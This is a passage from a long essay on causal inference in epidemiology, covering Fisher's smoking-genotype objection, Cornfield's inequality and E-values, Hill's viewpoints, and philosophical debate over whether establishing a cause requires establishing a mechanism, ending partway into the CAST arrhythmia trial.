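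Two further facts seemed to favour causation. Heavy smokers had a higher risk than light smokers, and the US Surgeon General, Burney (1959), reported that smokers who quit had a lower risk than those who continued, with the lowest risk among those who had quit at least ten years earlier. Fisher answered that these facts only restated the original correlation, because the genotype might be most common in heavy smokers, and people who can quit may never have had it. His answer is logically sound, but it requires the genotype to correlate with the number of cigarettes smoked and the time since quitting, as well as with whether a person smokes.

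The blog post *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes the epidemiologist Paul Stolley, who thought Fisher sounded "like a man with an axe to grind" and pointed out that Fisher smoked. This may explain why Fisher gave so much weight to the inhaling data, but it doesn't refute his main argument.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors, including Haenszel and Lilienfeld, argued that the excess risk was too large for an indirect association to explain. They could argue this without identifying a confounder, because they only needed to know how strong one would have to be to account for the excess.

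Suppose Fisher is right and smoking has no effect. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the genotype, and carriers are R times as likely as other people to get lung cancer. The risk ratio RR, which is smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk, is then

RR = (1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

Let k = p₁/p₀, so that the genotype is k times as common among smokers. Multiplying the denominator by k gives k + p₁(R − 1), which is larger than the numerator because k is greater than 1. RR is therefore smaller than k. It also can't exceed R, because the numerator is at most R and the denominator is at least 1.

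The genotype can therefore explain a ninefold risk only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiplies the risk of lung cancer by at least nine. If more than one in nine non-smokers carries it, the explanation fails, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would have to be carriers. If 5 per cent of non-smokers carry it and carriers have 21 times the risk of non-carriers, 85 per cent of smokers must be carriers.

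To explain the doctors' results, a single genotype would need an even stronger association with smoking. It would have to be at least 8 times as common among light smokers as among non-smokers, 20 times as common among moderate smokers and 32 times as common among heavy smokers. For example, it might occur in 3 per cent of non-smokers and in 24, 60 and 96 per cent of light, moderate and heavy smokers. Even then, the explanation works only if practically nobody without the genotype gets lung cancer. Fisher's twin data suggest that genes influence smoking, but far less strongly than this.

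Cornfield's inequality turns "there might be a confounder" into a claim about size, which people can compare with what they know, but it does not prove that no such genotype exists. Hill similarly said that anything so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect. The ratio of the death rates matters more here than the difference between them because it shows how strong a rival explanation would have to be. The difference shows how many deaths smoking causes, if it causes them.

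### The E-value

A confounder only nine times as common among smokers would have to be an extremely powerful cause of cancer to explain a ninefold risk. The formula above shows how the two strengths trade off. For given values of k and R, RR is largest when every smoker is a carrier, so that p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/k. This gives the largest risk ratio that confounding alone can produce:

B = kR / (k + R − 1)

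VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, use the same formula for any set of unmeasured confounders, whether or not the exposure has an effect. Dividing the observed risk ratio by B gives the smallest effect that could remain after accounting for the confounders. In one of their examples, babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed babies to die of respiratory infections. The study had not recorded whether the mothers smoked. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by 4 and was twice as common among the mothers who used formula, B would be 8/5 = 1.6, and at least a 2.4-fold effect would remain.

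They also propose a single number, the E-value. It is the smallest strength that would be enough if the confounder were linked equally strongly to the exposure and the outcome. Setting k = R = E and B = RR gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, and so

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For RR = 9, this is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. For RR = 1.3, it is 1.3 + √0.39, or about 1.9. A confounder with one weaker link needs a stronger one to make up for it:

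| Observed risk ratio | Times as common among the exposed (k) | Times the risk of disease (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | Infinite |
| 9 | 12 | 33 |
| 9 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | Infinite |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Cornfield's result is the extreme case in which one of the links is infinitely strong. *The impossible confounder*, a later paper that applies the idea to COVID-19 vaccines, uses a looser condition, that the product of the two strengths reach the observed risk ratio. By that test, two links of strength 3 could explain a ninefold risk, but they can produce a risk ratio of at most 1.8. The test therefore understates how strong a confounder would have to be.

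The E-value doesn't show whether a confounder of the required strength exists or how likely one is. How reassuring it is also depends on what the study has already adjusted for. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring after adjustment for income, education, occupation and wealth than for education alone. The E-value doesn't account for selection bias or measurement error, and it accounts for chance only if the analyst also calculates it for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. In the formula-feeding study, the E-value was 7.2 for the estimate but 3.0 for that end of the interval.

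Critics object that the E-value contains no new information. *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* points out that it rises almost linearly with the risk ratio, so anyone who knows one can work out the other, and that no general rule can determine which E-values are too small. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed 87 papers that used E-values and found that few concluded that confounding threatened their results, and that the E-values in those few overlapped with the E-values in the rest. The critics are right about the arithmetic, but expressing a risk ratio as the strength of confounding needed to explain it away can still help a reader who knows which confounders are plausible.

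The E-value is harder to judge when many confounders act together. Suppose ten independent factors each raise the risk of a disease by 35 per cent, and each occurs in 40.5 per cent of exposed people and 30 per cent of others. People with all ten factors have about 20 times the risk of people with none, and they are about 20 times as common among the exposed as among others. Both ratios exceed the E-value of 17.5, but together the factors produce a risk ratio of only about 1.4. Confounding can therefore exceed the E-value without coming close to explaining the correlation.

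### Hill's nine viewpoints

Size was only one part of the case. In his 1965 lecture to a new medical section on occupational disease, Hill listed nine aspects of a correlation to consider before calling it causal. He illustrated most of them with an example and added cautions to several:

| Viewpoint | Example or question | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Heavy smokers die of lung cancer at 20 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers | Weak correlations can also be causal |
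| Consistency | 29 studies that looked back from patients and 7 that followed people forward linked smoking to lung cancer | Repeating one design can repeat its errors |
| Specificity | Nickel refiners had too many cancers of the lung and nose, but not of other organs | Milk used to spread many different diseases |
| Temporality | Does a diet lead to a disease, or does early disease change the diet? | The order can be hard to tell when a disease develops slowly |
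| Biological gradient | Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes smoked | Exposure is often hard to measure |
| Plausibility | Does current biology support the claim? | It depends on the biology of the day |
| Coherence | The airways of smokers show changes in their lining | A lack of laboratory evidence does not cancel evidence from people |
| Experiment | Does the disease become less common when people stop smoking? | Such evidence is only sometimes available |
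| Analogy | After thalidomide, slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy would be enough | It is fair only in some circumstances |

Hill's entry on consistency partly answers Fisher's complaint about repetition. Hill agreed that repeating a study may add little, but he gave weight to similar results from different designs. For example, patients' faulty memories could bias all 29 backward-looking studies but not the cohort studies, though a genotype could still bias both.

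Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints was a necessary condition and that none could settle whether an association was causal. Later writers often make an exception for temporality, which is reasonable because a cause can't come after its effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) attributes that exception to Hill, but his lecture does not contain it.

Bradford Hill thought biological plausibility was helpful but was convinced that "we cannot demand" it. A nineteenth-century essayist ridiculed the idea that a passenger on an emigrant ship could catch typhus from the vermin on sick people's bodies, but body lice do spread typhus. John Snow linked cholera to polluted water in the 1850s, some thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium. No biological knowledge supported the first reports that chimney sweeps got more scrotal cancer or that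 rubella in pregnancy harmed babies.

The nickel refinery was Hill's clearest case of a cause without a known mechanism. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, compared with one expected from national death rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one expected. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, and men who joined after that had no excess of either cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted anyone would hesitate to call the evidence proof of an industrial hazard.

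His examples show that demanding biological support would have led people to reject some true claims, but not how many false claims it would also have excluded, because he chose correlations that turned out to be causal. He did ask for coherence, a weaker demand that a causal claim not seriously conflict with known facts about the disease. A claim can meet this demand even if nobody can explain how the cause works.

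Official committees gave some viewpoints more weight than others. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, examined how committees reasoned about four cancers in 1964 and 1982. Strength and coherence, which here included the gradient and biological plausibility, seemed to count most. In some cases the committees did not apply temporality or specificity.

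### What was known about the mechanism, and when

When Doll and Hill concluded in 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, they said they had no evidence about which substance was responsible. The only known carcinogen in tobacco smoke was arsenic, and they wondered whether it came from insecticides sprayed on the crop.

In 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44 per cent of the mice developed skin cancer. This showed that something in the tar could cause cancer in a living animal, but not that inhaled smoke causes cancer in a human lung, where the tissue and the dose are different.

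In its 1962 report, Britain's Royal College of Physicians rejected the common-cause explanation, concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. Two years later, the US Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* also concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men, and said that the evidence for women pointed the same way. By then, pathologists had found abnormal cells in smokers' airways, and chemists had isolated several substances from smoke that caused skin cancer in animals. But nobody had reliably produced lung cancer in animals with cigarette smoke, and nobody could trace the steps from a particular chemical to a human tumour. Philosophers still disagree about whether this evidence was enough to establish that a mechanism existed.

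In 1996, Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues gave a much more detailed account by studying benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in cigarette smoke that the body converts into a more reactive form. They exposed human cells to that form and looked at where it attached to p53, a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying. It attached most strongly at three positions where lung cancers often have mutations. The experiment tested only one of the many carcinogens in smoke, on cells in a laboratory, but it linked that chemical to a specific kind of damage found in patients' tumours.

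The demand for a mechanism continued even after this. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* quotes a 2003 statement by British American Tobacco, made in response to requests from the US Congress, that the causes of lung cancer were complex and that "the mechanism of causation" had not been scientifically established.

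## Does establishing a cause require establishing a mechanism?

Some philosophers accept that smoking causes lung cancer but hold a milder version of the tobacco company's view about mechanisms. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in the health sciences rest on evidence of mechanisms as well as correlations. Philosophers have disputed the claim ever since, partly because they disagree about what it requires.

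### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In Williamson's later wording, anyone who wants to establish a causal claim in medicine normally has to establish two things:

1. The supposed cause and effect are correlated, conditional on potential confounders.
2. Some mechanism explains cases of the effect by way of the cause, and it can account for the correlation.

Establishing a claim means supporting it well enough that researchers can use it as evidence for further claims. This takes high confidence that the claim is true and that new evidence won't overturn it. Doctors and governments can reasonably act with less confidence when a precaution is cheap or delay is dangerous.

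The word "normally" allows for exceptions. Some causes are absences, and no physical process can start from an absence. Others don't correlate with their effects. For example, an unstable atom may reach its ground state through either of two intermediate states. Whichever state occurs is a cause of the atom reaching its ground state, but neither makes that outcome more probable, because the atom would have got there anyway.

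The second condition requires showing only that a mechanism exists, so doctors could meet it for general anaesthetics without knowing how the drugs worked. Critics have often read the thesis as requiring the details of the mechanism, and some of their counterexamples depend on that reading.

### Two arguments for it

One argument for the thesis starts from the weakness of correlations:

1. A correlation between A and B can have many explanations, including chance, bias and confounding, and only one of them is that A causes B.
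2. Establishing the correlation is therefore not enough to establish that A causes B.
3. If A does cause B, some mechanism leads from A to B and accounts for the correlation. This distinguishes causation from the other explanations.
4. Researchers therefore have to establish that such a mechanism exists.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. But the philosopher Michael Wilde, who is sympathetic to the thesis, points out that they show only that a correlation is insufficient, and give little reason to think that an established mechanism is what's missing. Step 3 is meant to supply that reason, but researchers can often recognise something without checking its distinguishing feature directly. Cornfield and colleagues argued that most possible confounders were too weak to explain the correlation between smoking and lung cancer, and assigning treatments by coin toss removes confounding by design.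 Neither method involves tracing the steps between cause and effect.

Shan and Williamson's *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* (2023) shows most clearly the gap that a mechanism is supposed to fill. They ask researchers to allow for potential confounders, meaning variables that current evidence suggests might be confounders, but not for every possible confounder, since some are unforeseeable. A correlation can therefore hold after researchers allow for potential confounders and still be due to something nobody thought of. Evidence of a mechanism makes this less likely, but so does randomisation.

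The other argument starts from what people use causal claims for:

1. Doctors use causal claims to predict what a treatment will do. This works only if the cause makes a difference to the effect, so a causal claim implies a correlation.
2. Doctors also use causal claims to explain illnesses. Explaining an illness means pointing to the mechanism that produced it, so a causal claim implies that a mechanism exists.
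3. Anyone who establishes a claim also establishes whatever it implies.
4. Establishing a causal claim therefore requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism.

Step 2 is open to doubt. A doctor who tells a patient that he has lung cancer because he smoked has explained something, even if neither of them knows what a carcinogen is. The patient has learned that he probably would not have got the disease if he had not smoked.

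Even if every step is right, the argument does not show that researchers must identify a mechanism before they can accept a causal claim. Someone who establishes that a woman is a widow also establishes that she was once married, but they don't need to find the marriage certificate first. Similarly, in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, Broadbent (2011) is willing to interpret a causal claim in epidemiology as a claim that some mechanism exists, but he denies that researchers must identify the mechanism before accepting the claim. People in Turkey knew for centuries that adding water turns the spirit raki cloudy, and they didn't need to know why.

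### Causes that people accepted before they knew the mechanism

The philosopher Jeremy Howick lists treatments and hazards that doctors accepted before they knew the mechanism. The surgeon Percivall Pott linked soot to scrotal cancer in 1775, but chemists did not isolate the carcinogen benzo[a]pyrene until the 1930s. Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, relieves the symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease, though nobody fully understands how.

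These cases show that we can establish a cause without knowing the details of its mechanism, but they are a weaker objection to the view that we must establish that a mechanism exists. A patient's tremor often returns when doctors switch the current off and subsides when they switch it back on. It would be strange to accept that the current stops the tremor while doubting that any mechanism connects the two.

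Smoking is a harder case. In 1976 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published twenty years of results from the study of British doctors. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that they had established smoking as a cause of lung cancer, although the mechanism was still only plausible. Defenders of the thesis can reply that no one had established the cause, since Fisher's genotype remained possible, or that the evidence had also established that a mechanism existed.

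Wilde rejects both replies. Against the first, he notes that the Royal College of Physicians called smoking a cause in 1962 and proposed public measures that would have been harmful if it had been wrong. The proposals are weak evidence, because a disease that kills thousands of people a year can justify precautions before its cause is established. The College's explicit conclusion is better evidence, and Cornfield's argument had already made the genotype explanation very hard to believe. Against the second reply, Wilde objects that epidemiological studies reveal very little about the details of a mechanism. He is right, but the thesis doesn't require details, and good enough studies can show that some mechanism exists by ruling out other explanations. The second reply therefore succeeds in defending the thesis, but only by counting the evidence for the cause as evidence for the mechanism.

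Both sides also cite the work of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis as support. In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital trained medical students in one maternity clinic and midwives in another. In 1846 about 11 per cent of mothers died in the students' clinic, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 3 per cent in the midwives' clinic. Semmelweis noticed that students went from dissecting corpses to delivering babies. In 1847 he made them disinfect their hands with a chlorine solution, and in 1848 the death rate in each clinic was about 1.3 per cent. Many doctors still rejected his explanation, partly because it had no acceptable mechanism until germ theory provided one decades later.

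Russo and Williamson cite the Semmelweis case to support their thesis, because the medical profession accepted the cause only when a mechanism was known. Broadbent asks whether this is meant to describe what doctors did or to prescribe what they should have done. As a description, it may show only that they made a deadly mistake. As a prescription, it seems to imply that if germ theory had never appeared, doctors could still reasonably dismiss Semmelweis today, however often disinfection had worked.

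This is a strong objection to requiring an identified mechanism. It is weaker against Williamson's later version, because repeated success with chlorine would have been good evidence that the students' hands carried something harmful. Broadbent also points out that Semmelweis was wrong about the mechanism. He thought decaying animal matter entered the mother's body and made her blood decompose, and that error can't be part of why we now accept his conclusion. But he was right about an earlier step, that something was transferred from corpses to mothers, and disinfecting hands tested that step. His critics were wrong to treat the lack of a known mechanism as evidence that there was none.

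### Are well-run trials enough?

The thesis conflicts with much of evidence-based medicine, a movement that since the 1990s has encouraged doctors to rank evidence by the type of study it comes from, with trials and statistical summaries of trials at the top. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks reasoning from mechanisms lowest, and one American teaching hierarchy puts animal and laboratory research below "opinions". On this view, several well-run trials can establish that a treatment works even if nobody has studied the mechanism.

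Williamson agrees that trials can sometimes be enough, because good trials also provide indirect evidence that a mechanism exists. Phyllis Illari notes that "mechanistic evidence" can mean either evidence that a mechanism exists or evidence from a particular type of study, such as a laboratory experiment. Williamson's thesis requires only the first kind, which a trial can provide.

This reply seems to make the thesis trivial. If every cause has a mechanism, and a trial that establishes the cause thereby establishes the mechanism, no successful trial could be a counterexample. Williamson answers that his approach still leads to different recommendations from those of evidence-based medicine, since it sometimes makes trials unnecessary and sometimes overrides their results.

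Williamson's main example of an unnecessary trial concerns extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a treatment for newborn babies whose lungs are too immature to oxygenate their blood. A machine oxygenates it outside the body instead. Observational studies suggested that ECMO raised survival from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson, following the philosopher John Worrall, thinks the earlier evidence was sufficient.

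Williamson may be right, but the mechanism was only part of that evidence. Death rates fell by a factor of four, which gives an E-value of about 7.5, so only a very strong confounder could explain the difference. Some advocates of evidence-based medicine, including Paul Glasziou and colleagues, accept that effects this large can make trials unnecessary, so they can agree with Williamson about ECMO without accepting his thesis.

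In 2000, partly as a joke, Leonard Leibovici ran a trial in which someone prayed for a randomly chosen group of patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. Those patients had had shorter fevers and hospital stays than the others. Despite this result, hardly anyone concludes that prayer affects the past, and Williamson says this is because established science rules out a mechanism.

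We can also reject the result without relying on the thesis, because the effect was so improbable beforehand. Suppose a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. A positive result then multiplies the odds of an effect by 16. If the initial chance that prayer changes the past was one in a million, it is now about one in 60,000. Knowledge of mechanisms is one reason the initial chance is so low, so it matters, but it can make a causal claim more or less probable without being a separate requirement.

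In their book, Shan and Williamson separate two claims. "Object pluralism" is the claim that researchers need to establish both a correlation and a mechanism. "Study pluralism" is the claim that they should assess both association studies and mechanistic studies, where available. Williamson's advice about ECMO and prayer depends on study pluralism. A critic can accept that mechanistic studies deserve careful assessment and still consider object pluralism trivial or false.

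### Is a plausible mechanism enough?

Gillies responds to the smoking case by weakening the thesis. He thinks researchers have to establish a correlation, but the mechanism need only be plausible. A mechanism is plausible if general background knowledge supports it, even if nobody has tested it specifically. Gillies thinks the mechanism for smoking was plausible enough in 1976, because scientists knew that smoke contains many chemicals, that some of them probably reach the lungs, and that some chemicals cause tumours.

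Daniel Steel argues that social scientists can almost always propose a plausible mechanism, in which case the requirement would exclude very little. Gillies can answer that background knowledge must also support the mechanism. But Semmelweis's case is a problem for this stricter standard, because much of the medical knowledge of the 1840s counted against the idea that doctors' hands spread childbed fever. If the results with chlorine were nevertheless enough to establish that disinfection saved lives, even Gillies's version of the requirement is too strict.

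Wilde sees a different problem with weakening the thesis. If a causal claim implies that a mechanism exists, and establishing a claim also establishes what it implies, then nobody can establish a cause while its mechanism is only plausible. Gillies would therefore have to deny that causal claims imply mechanisms, and would lose the account of explanation that made mechanisms seem necessary. Defenders of the original thesis can keep that account, but they have to explain why smoking is not a counterexample.

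Wilde responds to this dilemma by applying the two versions at different stages. Before researchers have established a cause, they need evidence that makes a mechanism at least plausible. Once they have established the cause, they have also established that a mechanism exists. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence that a mechanism is plausible, but scientific conclusions often go beyond the evidence for them. For example, someone who examines a sample of emeralds and comes to know that all emeralds are green also knows the colour of emeralds that nobody has examined.

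The proposal is consistent, but it concedes most of what Broadbent wanted. The requirement of a plausible mechanism, rather than the original thesis, would determine what researchers have to do before they accept a cause. Wilde defends this requirement by arguing that a plausible mechanism helps rule out other explanations of a correlation. It does, but so do randomisation, the order of events and the size of the effect, and he gives no reason why a mechanism is always needed.

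### Evidential Pluralism in the social sciences

In *Applying Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences*, Shan and Williamson (2021) extend the thesis beyond medicine under the name Evidential Pluralism. They argue that governments have adopted the practices of evidence-based medicine. Britain's What Works Network, for example, evaluates social policies mainly with association studies, especially randomised trials.

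One of their examples of better practice is Jeremy Weinstein's research on civil wars. Weinstein argued that rebel groups with natural resources or a rich foreign patron commit more indiscriminate violence than poorer groups. He found this correlation in data on patterns of violence, and he interviewed people from rebel groups in Mozambique, Peru and Uganda to test a mechanism in which resources affect who joins a group and therefore how it is organised and how it fights.

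The philosopher Julian Reiss objects that a correlation and a mechanism can both be real while the causal claim is false. Suppose that watching violent television makes some people more violent by encouraging aggression and others less violent by putting them off violence, and that the two effects cancel out. Suppose also that poorer people watch more of it and, for other reasons, are more often violent. Researchers could then find both a correlation between watching and violence and a real mechanism that leads from one to the other, even though watching has no overall effect.

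Shan and Williamson reply that a careful researcher would adjust for social class, an obvious potential confounder, and look for opposing mechanisms. They require evidence about the whole "mechanism complex", all the mechanisms that link the two variables. They add that even the best method sometimes leads to a false conclusion. Their reply answers the objection, but it makes the requirement much harder to meet with mechanistic studies alone. To know that opposing mechanisms don't cancel out, researchers usually need to measure their net effect, which takes an association study.

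François Claveau raises the opposite objection, that economists can establish a cause without a correlation. His example is the claim that stricter conditions on unemployment benefits reduce unemployment. Nobody had a measure of strictness that was comparable across countries, so economists relied on models and on data about individuals. If he is right about this case and Howick is right about trials, either kind of evidence can be enough by itself.

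Shan and Williamson answer that studies in the Netherlands and Switzerland did find correlations between receiving sanctions or warnings and moving into work faster. They also doubt that anyone has established the claim for countries in general. That doubt seems justified, but the correlations are less relevant than Shan and Williamson suggest. If people under threat of sanctions take jobs that other unemployed people would have taken, they find work faster but the unemployment rate doesn't fall. By Shan and Williamson's definitions, a study of how fast individuals find work is a mechanistic study of the claim about unemployment rates. Claveau may therefore be right about what evidence economists had, but wrong that it was enough to establish the claim.

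Two commentaries on Shan and Williamson's book appeared in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* in 2025. In one of them, *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, Wilde (2025) examines the book's standard for establishing a claim. A false claim can occasionally meet this standard. Philosophers who think that only truths can be evidence will find it too lax, while those who think that people can establish some things just by looking, without prior evidence, will find it too strict. Wilde recommends that Shan and Williamson leave the standard open so that more people can accept their view.

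Historical cases can't test the thesis without a standard for how much evidence it takes to establish a cause. If it takes near-certainty, perhaps nobody had established the dangers of smoking until researchers knew a good deal about the mechanism. But Doll and Hill may have established them in the 1950s if it takes only enough evidence for other scientists to build on. Much of the dispute about the smoking case is over where to set this standard.

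The other commentary, *Evidential pluralism, epistemic causality and mixed methods research* (2025), accepts that Evidential Pluralism gives social scientists a good reason to combine quantitative and qualitative methods. It offers an equally strong reason based on explanation rather than evidence. For example, a researcher might interview rebels to understand why resources lead to violence, even if the statistics had already shown that they do.

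### What a cancer agency does in practice

Defenders of the thesis often cite the work of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the part of the World Health Organization that evaluates whether substances and other exposures cause cancer. When it evaluated mobile phones, the largest study had found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and another large study, from Sweden, had found one too. The evidence of a mechanism was weak. According to Williamson, the agency therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, although it did not rule out causation.

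In 2011 the agency classified radiation from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic", a category it uses when a causal interpretation is credible but it can't exclude chance, bias or confounding. There was reason for doubt besides the weak mechanism. In the largest study, regular phone users had fewer brain tumours overall than other people, which suggests that the people who agreed to take part were not representative. The agency's advisers recommended a new evaluation in 2019, and in 2024 a review for the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably do not increase the risk of brain cancer. The agency's caution was therefore reasonable, but someone who looked only at the association studies could have been just as cautious.

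Aristolochic acid, a compound in some Chinese herbal medicines, is a better example for the defenders. In 2002 the agency had evidence that the herbs caused cancer, but only limited evidence from human studies that the acid itself did. By its 2012 evaluation, there were few new human studies, but the evidence about the mechanism had become strong, and the agency concluded that the acid causes cancer. So evidence of a mechanism can help establish a cause when association studies alone are not enough, but it does not follow that every causal claim needs such evidence. Williamson himself mentions mists of strong inorganic acids as a possible example in which human studies were enough, though he says such examples are very rare.

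Some of the agency's other verdicts are harder to reconcile with the thesis. Defenders can argue that the agency should change its methods, or that it was implicitly relying on mechanisms when it applied findings from animals to people. Either may be true, but the agency's practice is weak evidence for the thesis if defenders count the verdicts that fit and propose changing the methods behind the rest. According to the University of Kent, work by the philosophers Wilde and Williamson has also informed the agency's methods for evaluating evidence, so recent verdicts that fit the thesis may partly reflect their advice.

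### Did neglect of mechanisms contribute to the replication crisis?

Williamson (2025), in *Is causal inference just statistical inference?*, argues that his approach, which requires scientists to establish a mechanism as well as an association, would leave them with fewer causal claims to retract. In the replication crisis, scientists found that many published results did not reappear when other researchers repeated the studies. Williamson considers some failures normal. He argues that they become a crisis when scientists have already treated an association as enough to establish a cause, because each failure then overturns a supposedly established claim. He says that the view of causal inference as a purely statistical problem has become increasingly dominant since about the 1990s, and that the crisis emerged alongside it.

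He offers no data for this, and the coincidence in time is weak evidence, since the sea level in Venice and the price of bread also rose together without one causing the other. Meehl was already complaining in 1990 that psychologists treated almost meaningless correlations as support for their theories. Williamson also cites Pearl as a leading example of the purely statistical view. This is misleading, because Pearl insists that causal conclusions need causal assumptions that can't come from the data.

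A larger problem is that a failed replication usually casts doubt on the correlation. In 2015 a group of psychologists reported repeating 100 studies, many of them experiments. A statistically significant effect had appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies, but it appeared in only 36 per cent of the repetitions. Small samples and selective publication can produce this pattern even if researchers never confuse correlation with causation. By Williamson's standard, researchers had not established the correlation, which is the first of his two conditions.

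Requiring a mechanism would still catch some of these errors, because any additional test would. Suppose that scientists test 1,000 causal claims, of which 100 are true, and that association studies detect 80 per cent of the real effects and give false positives for 5 per cent of the false claims. Suppose also that mechanistic studies support 80 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones, since researchers can often find some support for a mechanism that doesn't operate.

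| Evidence required | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One association study | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| One association study and one mechanistic study | 64 | 14 | 17% |
| Two association studies | 64 | 2 | 3% |

With these invented figures, the mechanistic study halves the share of false claims, but a second association study reduces it much more. This result depends on the 30 per cent figure, since a mechanistic study that rarely supported false claims would do as well as the second association study.

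The comparison also assumes that all the false positives are due to chance. If they are due to confounding, a second study of the same kind will usually repeat the error, which was Fisher's complaint about the smoking studies. A mechanistic study might then reveal an error that another association study would miss. But a confounded correlation that replicates does not add to the replication crisis. Neglecting mechanisms is therefore more likely to leave false causal claims uncorrected than to cause the failed replications that Williamson wants to explain.

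## When a plausible mechanism leads to the wrong conclusion

For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, partly because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. This sounded sensible, but sleeping on the stomach turned out to raise the risk of sudden infant death. Mistakes like this help explain why evidence-based medicine ranks reasoning from mechanisms so low. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences from a treatment, through the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients, such as living longer. We need an accurate description of those mechanisms, and we also need to know how each one responds to the treatment.

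### How the reasoning fails

A proposed mechanism may be missing steps. For example, anything a patient swallows passes through the body's metabolism, which nobody fully understands. Howick reproduces a small part of a standard metabolic chart that comes with 49 explanatory notes. According to one of them, it is still unknown which of two reactions happens first. A drug may therefore have effects that nobody thought to look for.

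Even if every step in the chain is correct, the treatment may set off another mechanism that works against it. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, notes that this can mask the expected benefit completely. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. To predict the net effect, we would need to know the direction and strength of each pathway and how often it operates.

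Researchers often measure an intermediate step instead of the outcome, because it changes sooner. Such a measurement is called a surrogate. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a list by the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets of four ways in which a surrogate can mislead. The examples here are simplified:

| Problem | Example |
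|---|---|
| The surrogate is not a cause of the outcome | Scrubbing the nicotine stains off a smoker's fingers does not prevent lung cancer |
| The disease has several causes, and the treatment affects only the one that the surrogate measures | A drug lowers cholesterol, but high blood pressure goes on damaging the arteries |
| The treatment works by a route that the surrogate does not measure | Regular walking prevents heart attacks in people whose weight stays the same |
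| The treatment has other effects, unrelated to the disease | A drug lowers blood pressure but damages the liver |

HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, may be an example of the first problem. The third can lead researchers to abandon a treatment that works.

A mechanism can also be a just-so story, invented to fit whatever a study finds. If a study found that coffee drinkers have fewer heart attacks, someone could cite the antioxidants in coffee, and if it found that they have more, someone could cite caffeine, which raises blood pressure. A mechanism doesn't support a claim if we could have found one just as easily had the claim been false. Wilde worries that a good story also discourages people from checking it. He quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who wrote that accounts of mechanisms "often give an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative".

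### Howick's conditions

Howick does not conclude that mechanistic reasoning is worthless. He would accept it as evidence for a treatment if it met two conditions:

1. The knowledge behind it is "not incomplete", meaning that researchers have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome and established how they behave under the treatment.
2. The reasoning explicitly allows for the complexity of these mechanisms and for the fact that they operate only with some probability.

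Howick's example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a less obstructed windpipe lets more air through. Howick thinks this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would improve breathing, at least after any short-term swelling had passed. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that breathing did improve, but he questions whether the trial was ethical.

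The example is convincing mainly because so little of it depends on unobserved biology. Comparative studies had already tested whether the treatment shrinks goitres and whether it has serious side effects. Only the step from a wider windpipe to easier breathing relied on mechanism alone. Few treatments have such a short causal chain. The first condition is also hard to check in other cases, because researchers can't list mechanisms they haven't discovered. Testing the treatment in people is often the only way to find out whether a mechanism has been missed.

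### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely than others to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, on the following reasoning:

drug → fewer extra beats → fewer fatal disturbances of rhythm → fewer deaths

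The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients who had had a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. One of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75 per cent). The investigators then randomised only these patients to receive either that drug or a placebo.

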